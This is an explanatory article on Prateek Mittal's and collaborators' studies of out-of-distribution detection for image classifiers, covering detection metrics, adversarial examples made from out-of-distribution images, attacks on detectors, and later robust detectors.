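# Prateek Mittal's work on out-of-distribution detection and open-world robustness

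## Inputs unlike the training data, and how detectors of them are judged

An image classifier, today usually a neural network, learns from labelled examples to assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has no output for "something else", so it assigns even a picture of a handwritten 7 to one of these ten classes. It can also give the wrong answer a high probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its top choice an average probability of 91%.

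Researchers call inputs from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and inputs from a different source out-of-distribution, or OOD. In the studies by Prateek Mittal, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his collaborators, an OOD input also belongs to a class missing from the classifier's list. If the classifier's ten classes include cats but not mushrooms, a photograph of a mushroom meets this condition, but a blurred photograph of a cat does not, even though it may look unlike the training photographs.

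An open-world system uses an OOD detector to select which inputs the classifier may answer. The rejected inputs need other treatment. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Open-world Machine Learning* that a self-driving car should slow down or stop, and that a diagnostic system should hand the case to a doctor. They use "open-world" more broadly, for systems that also sort the rejected inputs into new classes and learn those classes, whereas Mittal's studies stop at rejection.

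Mittal co-wrote three papers on this topic. In *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), joint lead authors Vikash Sehwag, Arjun Bhagoji and Liwei Song, with co-authors including Mung Chiang and Mittal, attacked classifiers and detectors with altered out-of-distribution images. The preprint dates from May, and a version titled *Analyzing the robustness of open-world machine learning* appeared in November at the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security. In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020), Song, Sehwag, Bhagoji and Mittal retested six detectors. They presented the work at the Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. In *SSD*, presented at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal described a detector that needs no labels.

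Most of the inputs come from six public image collections. A collection used for training in one experiment often provides the OOD images in another.

- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in the ten classes above.
- CIFAR-100: as many photographs of the same size, in 100 classes that range over mammals, fish, flowers, vehicles and household devices.
- SVHN: digits from street-view photographs of house numbers.
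- MNIST: 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits.
- ImageNet: more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.
- VOC12: photographs of everyday objects and animals from the 2012 PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge.

Some of the labels overlap (VOC12 also has cats), so Sehwag and colleagues chose OOD images only from classes outside the training list.

### A score and a threshold

An OOD detector computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in the score they use. A stricter threshold rejects more OOD inputs, but also more in-distribution ones.

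The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. For each class i, the last layer of the network computes a raw number fᵢ, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_N))

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest of these probabilities as the score and treated an input as suspect when the score was low. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the method as a baseline that is still not trivial to beat. The method relies on networks usually being less confident on OOD inputs than on inputs like their training data. In the 2019 study, CIFAR-10 networks had an average confidence of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.53 on unaltered OOD images.

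The gap is often narrower than that, partly because the softmax saturates. If one raw number exceeds each of the other nine by 7, its probability is already above 0.99, and a lead of 14 can only move it a little closer to 1. Two quite different inputs then get almost the same score. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed a detector called ODIN that divides the raw numbers by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 1,000, a value they used, and ten classes, the top probability is roughly

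0.1 × (1 + m/T)

where m is the margin of the top raw number over the average of all ten. The differences between inputs are now tiny, but they no longer vanish near 1, and a threshold can pick them up. ODIN also shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. Liang and colleagues found that this shift can help in-distribution images more than OOD images, which widens the gap.

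*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a more basic objection to confidence, which is that a softmax probability can be high for any input far from the boundary between classes, even in a region with no training data. Lee and colleagues therefore scored an input by its distance from the training data, using its features z, the vector of numbers that represents it just before the network's final layer. The features of training images from one class tend to form a cluster, so they computed the mean of each class's cluster and a single covariance matrix for all classes, then measured the Mahalanobis distance from the input to the nearest mean.

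For one cluster with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how much the training features vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks deviations in directions where the features vary widely and magnifies deviations in directions where they hardly vary.

Suppose the features have two uncorrelated components, with variances 100 and 1. An input 5 away from the mean along the first axis scores 5²/100 = 0.25, while an input 3 away along the second axis scores 3²/1 = 9. Euclidean distance would wrongly rank the first input as more unusual, at 5 against 3. A deviation of 5 along the first axis is common in training images, since the standard deviation there is 10. A deviation of at least 3 along the second axis is three or more standard deviations, which occurs about once in 370 cases if the features follow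 a bell curve. If the components are correlated, the same arithmetic applies along the principal axes of the cluster, each with its own variance.

### Counting what gets through

The FPR95 is the percentage of OOD images that pass a detector when its threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution images pass, so lower is better. Suppose a test has 1,000 images of each kind, and more suspicious images get higher scores. The threshold is set so that the 950 in-distribution images with the lowest scores pass. If 200 OOD images also pass, the FPR95 is 20%.

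AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the percentage of all possible pairs of one OOD image and one in-distribution image in which the OOD image has the higher score. If the OOD image scores higher in 940,000 of a million pairs, the AUROC is 94. Random scores give 50 and perfect separation gives 100. Because only the ranking matters, a misleading confidence can still be useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 90 on the noise images that received an average confidence of 91%, since genuine digits usually received more.

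Two detectors with the same FPR95 can have very different AUROCs. In the imaginary test, an FPR95 of 20% is compatible with any AUROC from 76 to 99, depending on how the scores spread out on either side of the threshold. Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in practice. If the same detector were given 10,000 ordinary images and 100 OOD ones, it would reject about 500 ordinary images and 80 OOD ones, so about six in seven rejections would be mistakes. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported a measure based on precision and recall.

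Results can depend on details of the method. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, used SVHN's images of house numbers as the OOD data, and let 95% of the CIFAR-10 images pass. The confidence baseline missed 67.5% of the house numbers, ODIN missed 13.5%, and Mahalanobis distance alone missed 45.5%. Adding either an ODIN-like pixel shift or distances from earlier layers brought that last figure below 9%, and adding both brought it to 3.6%. Mahalanobis distance therefore needed at least one of these additions to beat ODIN on this pair of datasets.

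An OOD input that the detector fails to flag can be called "missed" in any of these papers, but they differ on whether it is a false negative or a false positive. Sehwag and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so a missed one is a false negative. Song and colleagues and *SSD* (2021) treat in-distribution inputs as the positives, so a missed OOD input is a false positive, hence the "FPR" in FPR95.

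The choice of OOD images matters at least as much as the choice of measure. House numbers look little like CIFAR-10 photographs, and good detectors separate the two fairly well. Separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 is much harder, partly because their classes are similar. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) notes that the bears and foxes in CIFAR-100 resemble the dogs and cats in CIFAR-10. The photographs also have the same size and a similar style, so a detector gets little help from texture or sharpness and has to rely on what the picture shows. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, classifies this pair as "near-OOD" and digits, textures and scenes as "far-OOD".

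Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that for networks trained on CIFAR-100, the best earlier AUROC was around 85 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and close to 99 with SVHN. They also took the harder CIFAR-10 test themselves and estimated human performance at 96, though they don't claim this is the best a person could do. Their own detector, which used a large network pretrained on a much bigger image collection, also reached 96. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still includes this pair of datasets among its near-OOD tests. *Don't Collapse Your Features* uses only 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, to avoid look-alike classes, so its "CIFAR-100" results are not comparable with results on the full dataset.

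### Images altered on purpose

A system might meet any of the inputs described so far by accident. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The change is limited by a budget ε, and in most of the attacks in Mittal's studies, no pixel value may change by more than ε. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, ε = 8 lets each value change by about 3% of the range, which is hard to notice. For models trained on MNIST, Sehwag and colleagues use a scale of 0 to 1, and their ε of 0.3 is equal to about 76 on the 0 to 255 scale. They consider only attackers who want one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. The target success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the classifier puts in the class the attacker chose.

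The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's loss for the target class and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a pixel's total change then exceeds ε, PGD reduces it to ε. The 2019 study repeated this cycle for 100 to 1,000 rounds.

The main defence is adversarial training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Aleksander Madry and colleagues train the network on adversarial versions of the training images instead of the originals, keeping the correct labels. This lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat. Sehwag and colleagues list a normally trained network that classifies 95.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and an adversarially trained network of the same design that classifies 87.2% correctly.

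Those training examples all start from in-distribution images, but an attacker in an open world has no reason to start from one. Sehwag and colleagues use the term "OOD adversarial example" for an altered image that was OOD to begin with. Such an image may lie well outside anything the training covered. It is also hard for a confidence-based detector to catch, because raising the target class's probability to fool the classifier also pushes the image past the detector's threshold.

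## The 2019 study: adversarial examples made from out-of-distribution images

By 2019, researchers knew that a network can label an image confidently even if it resembles nothing in the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) mutated images over many generations and kept the ones that a network labelled most confidently. The results were abstract patterns and static that people could not recognise, yet networks classified many of them as digits or everyday objects with 99.99% confidence. Sehwag and colleagues credit Nguyen and colleagues, among others, with hinting that an attacker does not need in-distribution images.

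Mittal's group had already tried the idea on traffic signs. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered well-known logos and blank discs so that a classifier labelled them as real traffic signs, which they called an "Out-of-Distribution attack". An adversarially trained classifier still assigned 11.4% of the altered logos to the class the attacker chose, compared with 2.5% of the altered traffic signs. The counts behind these percentages are small (about 16 of 140 logo images, which came from only seven logos, and 11 of 440 sign images). The 2019 study made the same comparison with standard datasets.

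Two arguments motivate the study. First, an attack that makes the classifier highly confident also gets past a detector that relies on confidence. Second, adversarial training teaches a network to keep the right label only near its training images and new images from the same source, so it doesn't control the output near out-of-distribution inputs such as a photograph of a mushroom or a patch of noise.

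Sehwag and colleagues tested both arguments in the May preprint on 11 networks, each trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each training set, they drew OOD images from five sources: the other two collections, VOC12, 10,000 photographs from the internet, and 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, whose pixel values are drawn at random from a bell curve. In nearly all the tests, the attacker fully knew the network and its defences. The target was either the class the network ranked least likely or a random class other than the one it gave the unaltered image.

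Although the starting image can be anything, limiting the changes is useful for two reasons. It keeps a photograph recognisable, so that a harmless logo still looks like one. It also allows a fair measure of how close a successful attack lies to an arbitrary starting point. Only the second reason applies to noise, and an attacker who starts from noise could in practice ignore the limit and do better.

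### Getting past the detectors

The ODIN test used a network trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered images from every OOD source. After an attack with ε = 8, it missed 69% of the ImageNet images, 73% of the MNIST digits, 74% of the VOC12 images and 82% of the internet photographs. With ε = 16, it missed between 97.4% and 99.8%, so it rejected attacked images less often than genuine CIFAR-10 images, of which it rejected 5%. According to Song and colleagues, the 2019 attacks targeted the classifier, whereas their own 2020 attacks targeted the classifier and detector together.

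The results for noise were quite different. On the same network, ODIN missed none of the attacked noise images at ε = 8 and only 4.2% at ε = 16, but on a wide residual network it missed nearly all of them. An appendix to the preprint points to a possible reason. A network of that design gave even unaltered noise an average probability of 0.97 for one particular class, so the attack may have needed to change the noise very little. The figures for photographs come from a single network, so they may also depend on its design.

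The other detector, a confidence-calibrated classifier, comes from the researchers who proposed the Mahalanobis method. They train the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it receives synthetic images from the edge of the training data. In the 2019 test, it missed 16.5% of unaltered images from ImageNet and 11.7% from VOC12. Attacks raised the miss rate for the three photographic sources to between 42.5% and 47.5%, and doubling ε barely changed it. The detector missed only about 5% of attacked digits and 21 to 22% of attacked noise.

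The detector's apparent partial resistance may only reflect a weak attack. Sehwag and colleagues found that the share of images the detector missed stayed well below 100% even when they removed the limit on changes. They suspected that the network's gradients, which the attack uses to decide how to change each pixel, carried too little information. An attacker with no limit could turn any picture into a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the detector passes 95% of those. The attack therefore missed solutions that certainly exist, so 47.5% is best read as a minimum for what a better attack could achieve.

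### Robust training and the fourfold figure

Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, target success climbs quickly to 100% for both in-distribution and OOD starting images. Differences appear once the network has some robustness. The table gives target success rates, in percent, for two defended networks. The first is an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8 in both training and attack. The second is an MNIST network trained with a provable defence by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, with ε = 0.1 in both, on a scale of 0 to 1.

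| Starting images | CIFAR-10 network, random target | CIFAR-10 network, least likely target | MNIST network, random target | MNIST network, least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9 | 5.1 | 67.2 | 30.3 |
| MNIST | 5.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 44.9 | 4.9 | 72.1 | 33.6 |
| VOC12 | 54.9 | 11.3 | 68.7 | 29.9 |
| Internet photographs | 46.3 | 12.2 | 58.4 | 26.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9 | 7.1 | 79.0 | 0 |

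The preprint's abstract reports that OOD adversarial examples achieve ["up to 4×" higher target success]. That figure comes only from noise inputs to the CIFAR-10 network, which had a target success rate of 87.9%, 3.8 times the 22.9% for CIFAR-10 images. Photographs from OOD sources did about twice as well as CIFAR-10 images, and handwritten digits did worse.

The gap was far wider on an adversarially trained MNIST network, at 1.5% for altered digits compared with 95 to 100% for every other source. The fourfold ratio is therefore neither typical of the study's results nor the largest.

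OOD images have an advantage mainly against two of the five defences mentioned in the abstract, the two kinds of robust training. Two others, adversarial logit pairing and feature squeezing, already failed against most altered in-distribution images. The fifth, MagNet, uses a second network that learns to reproduce training images, and treats an input as suspect if the copy differs too much from the original. With CIFAR-10 as training data, attacks from OOD photographs succeeded slightly more often than attacks from CIFAR-10 images, at up to 97.3% compared with 90.1%. With MNIST, OOD images did worse, as 32.3% of attacks from digits succeeded and at most 1.2% from any other source. Photographs and noise differed from their copies by about ten times MagNet's threshold, and the attack could not reduce that difference enough while also reaching the target class.

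### What the comparison measures

The 22.9% and 87.9% figures are not quite comparable. An attack that starts from a photograph of a dog has to overcome the network's training to classify slightly altered versions of such photographs as "dog". A noise image has no true class. The adversarially trained network had an average confidence of 0.93 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but only 0.52 on unaltered noise, so attacks that started from noise had less to overcome.

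The harm also differs. An attack on the dog photograph turns a right answer into a wrong one, but for noise all ten possible answers are already wrong, so the attack changes only which wrong answer the classifier gives and how confident it is. Target success on OOD images therefore measures the attacker's control over the output, not how many extra mistakes the classifier makes.

That control has limits on the CIFAR-10 network. When the target was the least likely class, the success rate of attacks starting from noise fell from 87.9% to 7.1%, and attacks starting from ImageNet images succeeded no more often than those starting from CIFAR-10 images. Attacks starting from VOC12 images and internet photographs still succeeded about twice as often, but only 11 to 12% of the time.

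The preprint's results for a provably trained CIFAR-10 network are weaker evidence. The attack's success rate rose from 15.1% when it started from CIFAR-10 images to 29.1% when it started from noise. The provable defence calculates an upper limit on the loss that any change within ε could cause for a given labelled image, and trains the network to keep this limit low. Training with ε = 8 left a network that classified only 27.1% of unaltered test images correctly, so Sehwag and colleagues used one trained with ε = 2 and attacked it with ε = 8. The guarantee does not cover attacks that large, even on CIFAR-10 images. It does not cover OOD images at any ε, because the calculation starts from a labelled image of a known class, so a successful attack from noise does not contradict the proof.

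The MNIST results are more reliable because the provably trained network faced the same ε in the attack as in training. Target success still rose from 0.6% with digits to between 58% and 79% with the other sources. When the attack targeted the least likely class, it succeeded on between 27% and 34% of the photographs and on none of the digits. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, targeting that class succeeded for 92% to 100% of the non-digit images. Robustness on in-distribution images can therefore be a very poor guide to robustness on other inputs, although the gap varies a lot with the network and the starting images.

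The lack of a true class also does not weaken the results for detectors. A detector should reject a picture of a mushroom whether or not someone has altered it, but ODIN mostly stopped rejecting such pictures once they were altered.

### Tests on working systems

Sehwag and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service, which sorts images into "safe" and four objectionable categories. They used 30 pictures of digits, clothing and noise, all of which the service at first labelled safe. The attack moved every picture into each of the four other categories, with an average confidence of 0.7. An attacker could use this to flood human moderators with harmless pictures. However, "safe" is a correct label for a picture of a digit, so these images are OOD only in that they probably look unlike the service's training data.

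The preprint gives a 95.2% success rate for printed traffic signs, a figure from an earlier workshop paper. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) filmed printed signs from a moving car and counted the video frames in which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. The success rate was 95.2% for signs designed from blank discs, 56.6% for altered logos and 95.7% for altered real traffic signs. The test shows that such attacks can survive printing and changes in viewing angle, but it provides no evidence that OOD images work better than real signs against an undefended classifier.

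In the abstract of the November workshop version, Sehwag and colleagues no longer mention the fourfold figure, the 11 networks or the tests on working systems. They put the failure of OOD detectors first, which suits the evidence better, and call their proposed defence a "preliminary design".

### Adding a background class

The defence gives the CIFAR-10 classifier an eleventh output, the background class, for anything that belongs to none of the ten. Training then uses adversarial versions of both kinds of image. The network learns to give altered CIFAR-10 images their correct labels and to put altered OOD images in the background class. In symbols, training minimises

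α · L(x_in, y) + (1 − α) · L(x_OOD, background)

where L is the loss on the adversarial training examples, y is the correct label of the CIFAR-10 image, and α sets the balance between the two parts. An attack now succeeds only if the image avoids the background class and also lands in the class the attacker chose.

Nguyen and colleagues had already tried parts of this idea. They added a class for their "fooling images", retrained the network, and evolved new images against it. On ImageNet, the network's median confidence in the evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, the added class did not help even after 15 rounds of retraining.

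Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) came even closer in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They used a technique similar to adversarial training to lower a network's confidence far from its training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* explains that the technique considers both each out-of-distribution training point and the worst case in its neighbourhood. Sehwag and colleagues call their work the first rigorous study of OOD adversarial examples, a claim that is more convincing for their attacks on detectors than for the principle behind their defence.

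The researchers trained with 5,000 OOD images, the same number as CIFAR-10 has for each class. With ImageNet images in the background class, the target success rate of other altered ImageNet images fell from 44.9% to 7.4% at ε = 8. Training on VOC12 images instead lowered it to 15.8%, so the network gained some protection against a source it had not seen. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell by at most 1 percentage point with one OOD source, and by 3.1 points with four sources together.

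The protection was uneven. Training on MNIST digits hardly helped against attacks made from ImageNet images, which still succeeded 42.9% of the time. After training on VOC12, 32.2% of attacks made from VOC12 images still succeeded, and training on all four sources lowered this only to 31.6%. With ε = 16, every attack made from noise succeeded against the network trained on VOC12.

The method also requires someone to choose OOD images in advance. Sehwag and colleagues write that robustness against all OOD inputs remains the main challenge, and they call for robust detectors that work without OOD examples.

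## The 2020 study: six detectors retested, and later attempts at robust ones

The 2019 attacks covered only two detectors, both based on the classifier's confidence. In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song and colleagues tested six, and most of their tests involved no attacker. They wanted to know whether detectors that do well in their developers' own experiments still do well on other data or with another network.

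- ODIN uses the classifier's confidence, after a temperature adjustment and a small pixel shift.
- Network Agnostophobia also uses confidence, but trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly when it receives OOD images.
- Outlier Exposure is similar, and also adds a term for OOD images to the training loss.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class mean.
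- The autoencoder detector, like MagNet, rejects inputs that a separate network copies badly.
- Deep-SVDD encloses the training images' features, also from a separate network, in a sphere and rejects anything outside it.

Song and colleagues first tested each detector on a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 images from each of six OOD sources. They then changed either the network or the training data and kept the rest of the set-up the same. In every test, they set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution images passed. The table gives the percentage of unmodified OOD images that each detector missed in the original set-up.

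| Detector | ImageNet | VOC12 | Internet photographs | MNIST | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7 | 17.8 | 30.3 | 28.2 | 13.3 | 12.1 |
| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 15.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 31.1 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 18.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3 | 10.8 | 76.5 | 8.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder | 53.5 | 56.1 | 93.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep-SVDD | 58.6 | 51.6 | 97.9 | 59.8 | 18.4 | 0 |

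The Mahalanobis detector was the best of the six on ImageNet and VOC12, but it missed more than three quarters of the ordinary internet photographs. A developer who had tested only on ImageNet and VOC12 would have chosen it without knowing about this weakness. The three detectors that use confidence missed 14% to 30% of the internet photographs, while the other three missed 76% to 98%. With 1,000 images per source, sampling error is about 3 percentage points at most, which is too small to explain these gaps.

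### Changing the network, the training data or the image quality

When Song and colleagues switched to a DenseNet, a different network design, Outlier Exposure went from missing no Gaussian noise to missing 99.5% of it. ODIN's miss rate fell from 28.2% to 6.0% on digits but rose from 12.1% to 53.3% on uniform noise. The study gives one figure per combination, so it doesn't show how much results vary when the same network is retrained, and that variation may explain some of these changes.

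They also changed the training data to Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and reported results for two detectors. ODIN now missed every noise image of both kinds and 86.4% of the VOC12 images. The Mahalanobis detector still caught all the noise but missed 92.3% of the VOC12 images.

They also applied 22 kinds of corruption to the OOD images, such as blurring, noise, and changes in geometry or weather. Added noise tended to help the ODIN and Mahalanobis detectors. Blurring and geometric changes raised the Mahalanobis detector's miss rate about fivefold on VOC12 and ImageNet, but slightly lowered it on digits and internet photographs. The increases are surprising because the training data contains nothing like the damaged images, so one would expect them to be easier to reject.

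Detection is harder when the in-distribution images are also corrupted. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) added Gaussian noise to both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The AUROCs of eight existing detectors, which were 75 or more on clean images, fell to between 54 and 63, not far above the 50 expected from guessing.

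### An attack on the whole system

To control an open-world system's answer, an attacker has to get past the detector and also steer the classifier. Song and colleagues combined the two goals in one quantity, which the attack makes as small as possible:

λ · D(x) + L(x, T)

D(x) is the detector's suspicion score for the altered image x, such as its Mahalanobis distance or copying error, and L(x, T) is the classifier's loss for the target class T. The weight λ balances the two. If λ is too low, the classifier assigns the image to the target class but the detector rejects it, and if λ is too high, the detector accepts the image but the classifier assigns it to another class. Song and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the best result. They assumed that the attacker knows the whole system, and set ε = 8.

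An attack counts as a success only if the image passes the detector and the classifier assigns it to the attacker's chosen class. The success rate was above 95% in 20 of the 36 combinations of detector and OOD source. For photographs, it was at least 82.5% against every detector. Against the Mahalanobis detector, which the 2019 study had not attacked, the success rate for altered ImageNet images was 87.1%.

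Most of the exceptions involve noise. Attacks that started from either kind of noise never succeeded against the Mahalanobis or autoencoder detectors, and those that started from uniform noise succeeded at most 60% of the time against the other four. The autoencoder detector also stopped every altered MNIST digit. Changes of 8 per pixel were apparently too small to make these inputs resemble CIFAR-10 photographs by the measures those detectors use. As in the 2019 tests, an attacker who exceeded that limit might do better.

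### The cost of robust training

Song and colleagues then replaced the classifier with an adversarially trained one. The table gives their results for ImageNet images, in percent.

| Detector | Unmodified images missed, normal training | Unmodified images missed, adversarial training | Attack success, normal training | Attack success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7 | 72.8 | 100 | 20.0 |
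| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2 | 58.6 | 97.1 | 39.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 31.1 | 68.6 | 100 | 32.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3 | 46.0 | 87.1 | 41.0 |
| Autoencoder | 53.5 | 53.5 | 82.5 | 25.6 |
| Deep-SVDD | 58.6 | 58.6 | 99.5 | 41.5 |

Adversarially training the classifier cut the attack's success rate against ODIN from 100% to 20.0%. But it also raised the share of unmodified ImageNet images that ODIN missed from 24.7% to 72.8%, and missed images receive a wrong label even without an attacker. The autoencoder and Deep-SVDD detectors don't use the classifier, so their miss rates on unmodified images, which were already high, didn't change.

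The 20.0% also understates the possible failures, because 49.2% of the attacked ImageNet images still passed ODIN, mostly without reaching the chosen class. More of the unmodified images passed (72.8%), probably because pushing an image towards a new class often left the robust classifier with low confidence. An attacker who wanted any wrong answer would therefore have done better leaving the images unmodified.

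Song and colleagues attribute the loss to the robust network's features, which separate in-distribution from OOD data less well. They plotted the features with t-SNE, which reduces long vectors to points on a flat map. CIFAR-10 was clearly separate from the OOD data in the normal network but overlapped with it considerably in the robust one. Such maps can distort distances, but the Mahalanobis detector works directly on the features, and its results also suggest weaker separation for ImageNet and VOC12, where its miss rate rose from 10.8% to 63.5%. The rate hardly changed on digits and noise, so the loss of separation does not affect all OOD data equally.

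The study ends with three recommendations. Developers should check detectors on several networks and training datasets. Detectors should behave consistently across different OOD datasets and corrupted versions of them. Open-world systems should withstand attackers who adapt to the defence, and tests should include OOD adversarial examples.

### Later attacks and defences

Chen, Li and colleagues described a similar attack on detectors in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020), a few months before the workshop. They cite the 2019 Princeton study but not the 2020 one. They also considered the opposite attack, in which someone alters a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the car fails to respond. With both kinds of image altered by at most ε = 1, ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.9 to 28.5, far worse than guessing.

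Their defence, ALOE, trains the classifier on altered versions of both in-distribution and OOD images. The 2019 background-class defence did this too, but ALOE teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for OOD images instead of adding a class. ALOE reached an AUROC of 98.3 on unaltered images and 91.3 under attack, compared with 98.5 and 25.1 for plain Outlier Exposure. The trade-off seemed almost to have disappeared, but the attack used ε = 1, only an eighth of the Princeton budget.

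Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, repeated the test with ε = 8 in both training and attack. ALOE, scored by confidence, reached 84.3 on unaltered images. Its score fell to 53.8 when they altered only the OOD images, as the Princeton attacks do, and to 28.7 when they also altered the in-distribution images.

They also showed why an attack has to target the detector. OSAD, a defence whose developers had attacked only the classifier, kept an AUROC of 81.3 under that kind of attack but dropped to 54.4 when the attack targeted detection. Another possible reason they gave for the trade-off is that adversarial training lowers a classifier's accuracy, which OOD detection depends on.

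A stronger attack can always lower figures like these. A certified detector comes with a proof that no change within ε can move its score past a certain limit. One technique for producing such proofs, interval bound propagation, gives each pixel a range of values and calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) lists it among the defences researchers have tried for OOD detectors. Work on certified detection includes *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), by Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, and *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), which cites the 2019 Princeton preprint.

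Other researchers looked for better OOD training data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed ATD, in which one network generates OOD features and another learns to tell them from real ones. The training also includes altered real images, both in-distribution and OOD.

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, used an image generator to turn training images into related objects outside the known classes, for example a screw into a nail. They trained the classifier on altered versions of both the original and generated images, with an extra class for the generated ones, much like the 2019 background class. The results depended heavily on the OOD images used in training. In a test where one CIFAR-10 class at a time counted as normal, the AUROC under attack was 15.2 with noise, 69.3 with ImageNet images and 70.2 with generated images. With MNIST digits as the normal data, it was 42.8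 with ImageNet images and 94.6 with generated ones.

Mirzaei and Mathis retested these defences with CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as the only OOD source. The table compares AUROCs from the retest with those from the developers' own tests, which averaged over several OOD datasets. Attacks altered both in-distribution and OOD images, with ε = 8 in every test except the developers' test of ALOE.

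| Detector | Own test, unaltered | Own test, attacked | Retest, unaltered | Retest, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, normal training | – | – | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Confidence, adversarial training | – | – | 79.3 | 16.0 |
| ALOE | 98.3 | 91.3 (ε = 1) | 78.8 | 16.1 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 69.3 | 82.0 | 37.1 |
| RODEO | 93.2 | 69.5 | 75.6 | 37.8 |
| AROS | – | – | 88.2 | 80.1 |

Mirzaei and Mathis explain that the earlier averages for ATD and RODEO included easy datasets such as MNIST. Mirzaei was also the lead author of *RODEO*, so the low figure for that method comes from one of its own developers.

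For AROS, their own detector, they first train a classifier adversarially on in-distribution images, then create artificial OOD features by sampling points that are unlikely under the distribution of the real features. Another layer changes the features step by step according to a differential equation. Training encourages in-distribution and OOD features to settle at separate stable points, so that a slightly perturbed input returns to the same point. The theory covers only sufficiently small perturbations and does not guarantee that ε = 8 is small enough. The strongest attack they tried lowered the AUROC to 76.4.

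The trade-off is much smaller in AROS than in the confidence detector. Adversarial training lowered the confidence detector's AUROC by 8.6 points on unaltered images and raised it by 16 under attack. In AROS, adversarial training of the classifier lowered AUROC by 1.9 points on unaltered images and raised it by 23.4 under attack. But AROS still does worse on unaltered images than four less robust detectors, averaging 82.0 over 15 pairs of datasets while they averaged 88 to 93. Under attack, it averaged 74.0 and they averaged at most 5.6. Even on unaltered images, AROS had an FPR95 of 39.3% with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data.

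Detectors that work without retraining the classifier have gained less. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces ROSS, which scores 25 noisy copies of each image and takes the median. It also raises the score of an image that already looks in-distribution if the copies agree closely. The paper cites none of the Princeton studies, but its results agree with the 2020 findings. In tests that altered only OOD images, with ε = 8, existing CIFAR-10 detectors scored between 3 and 20. ROSS scored 51 to 59, only slightly better than guessing.

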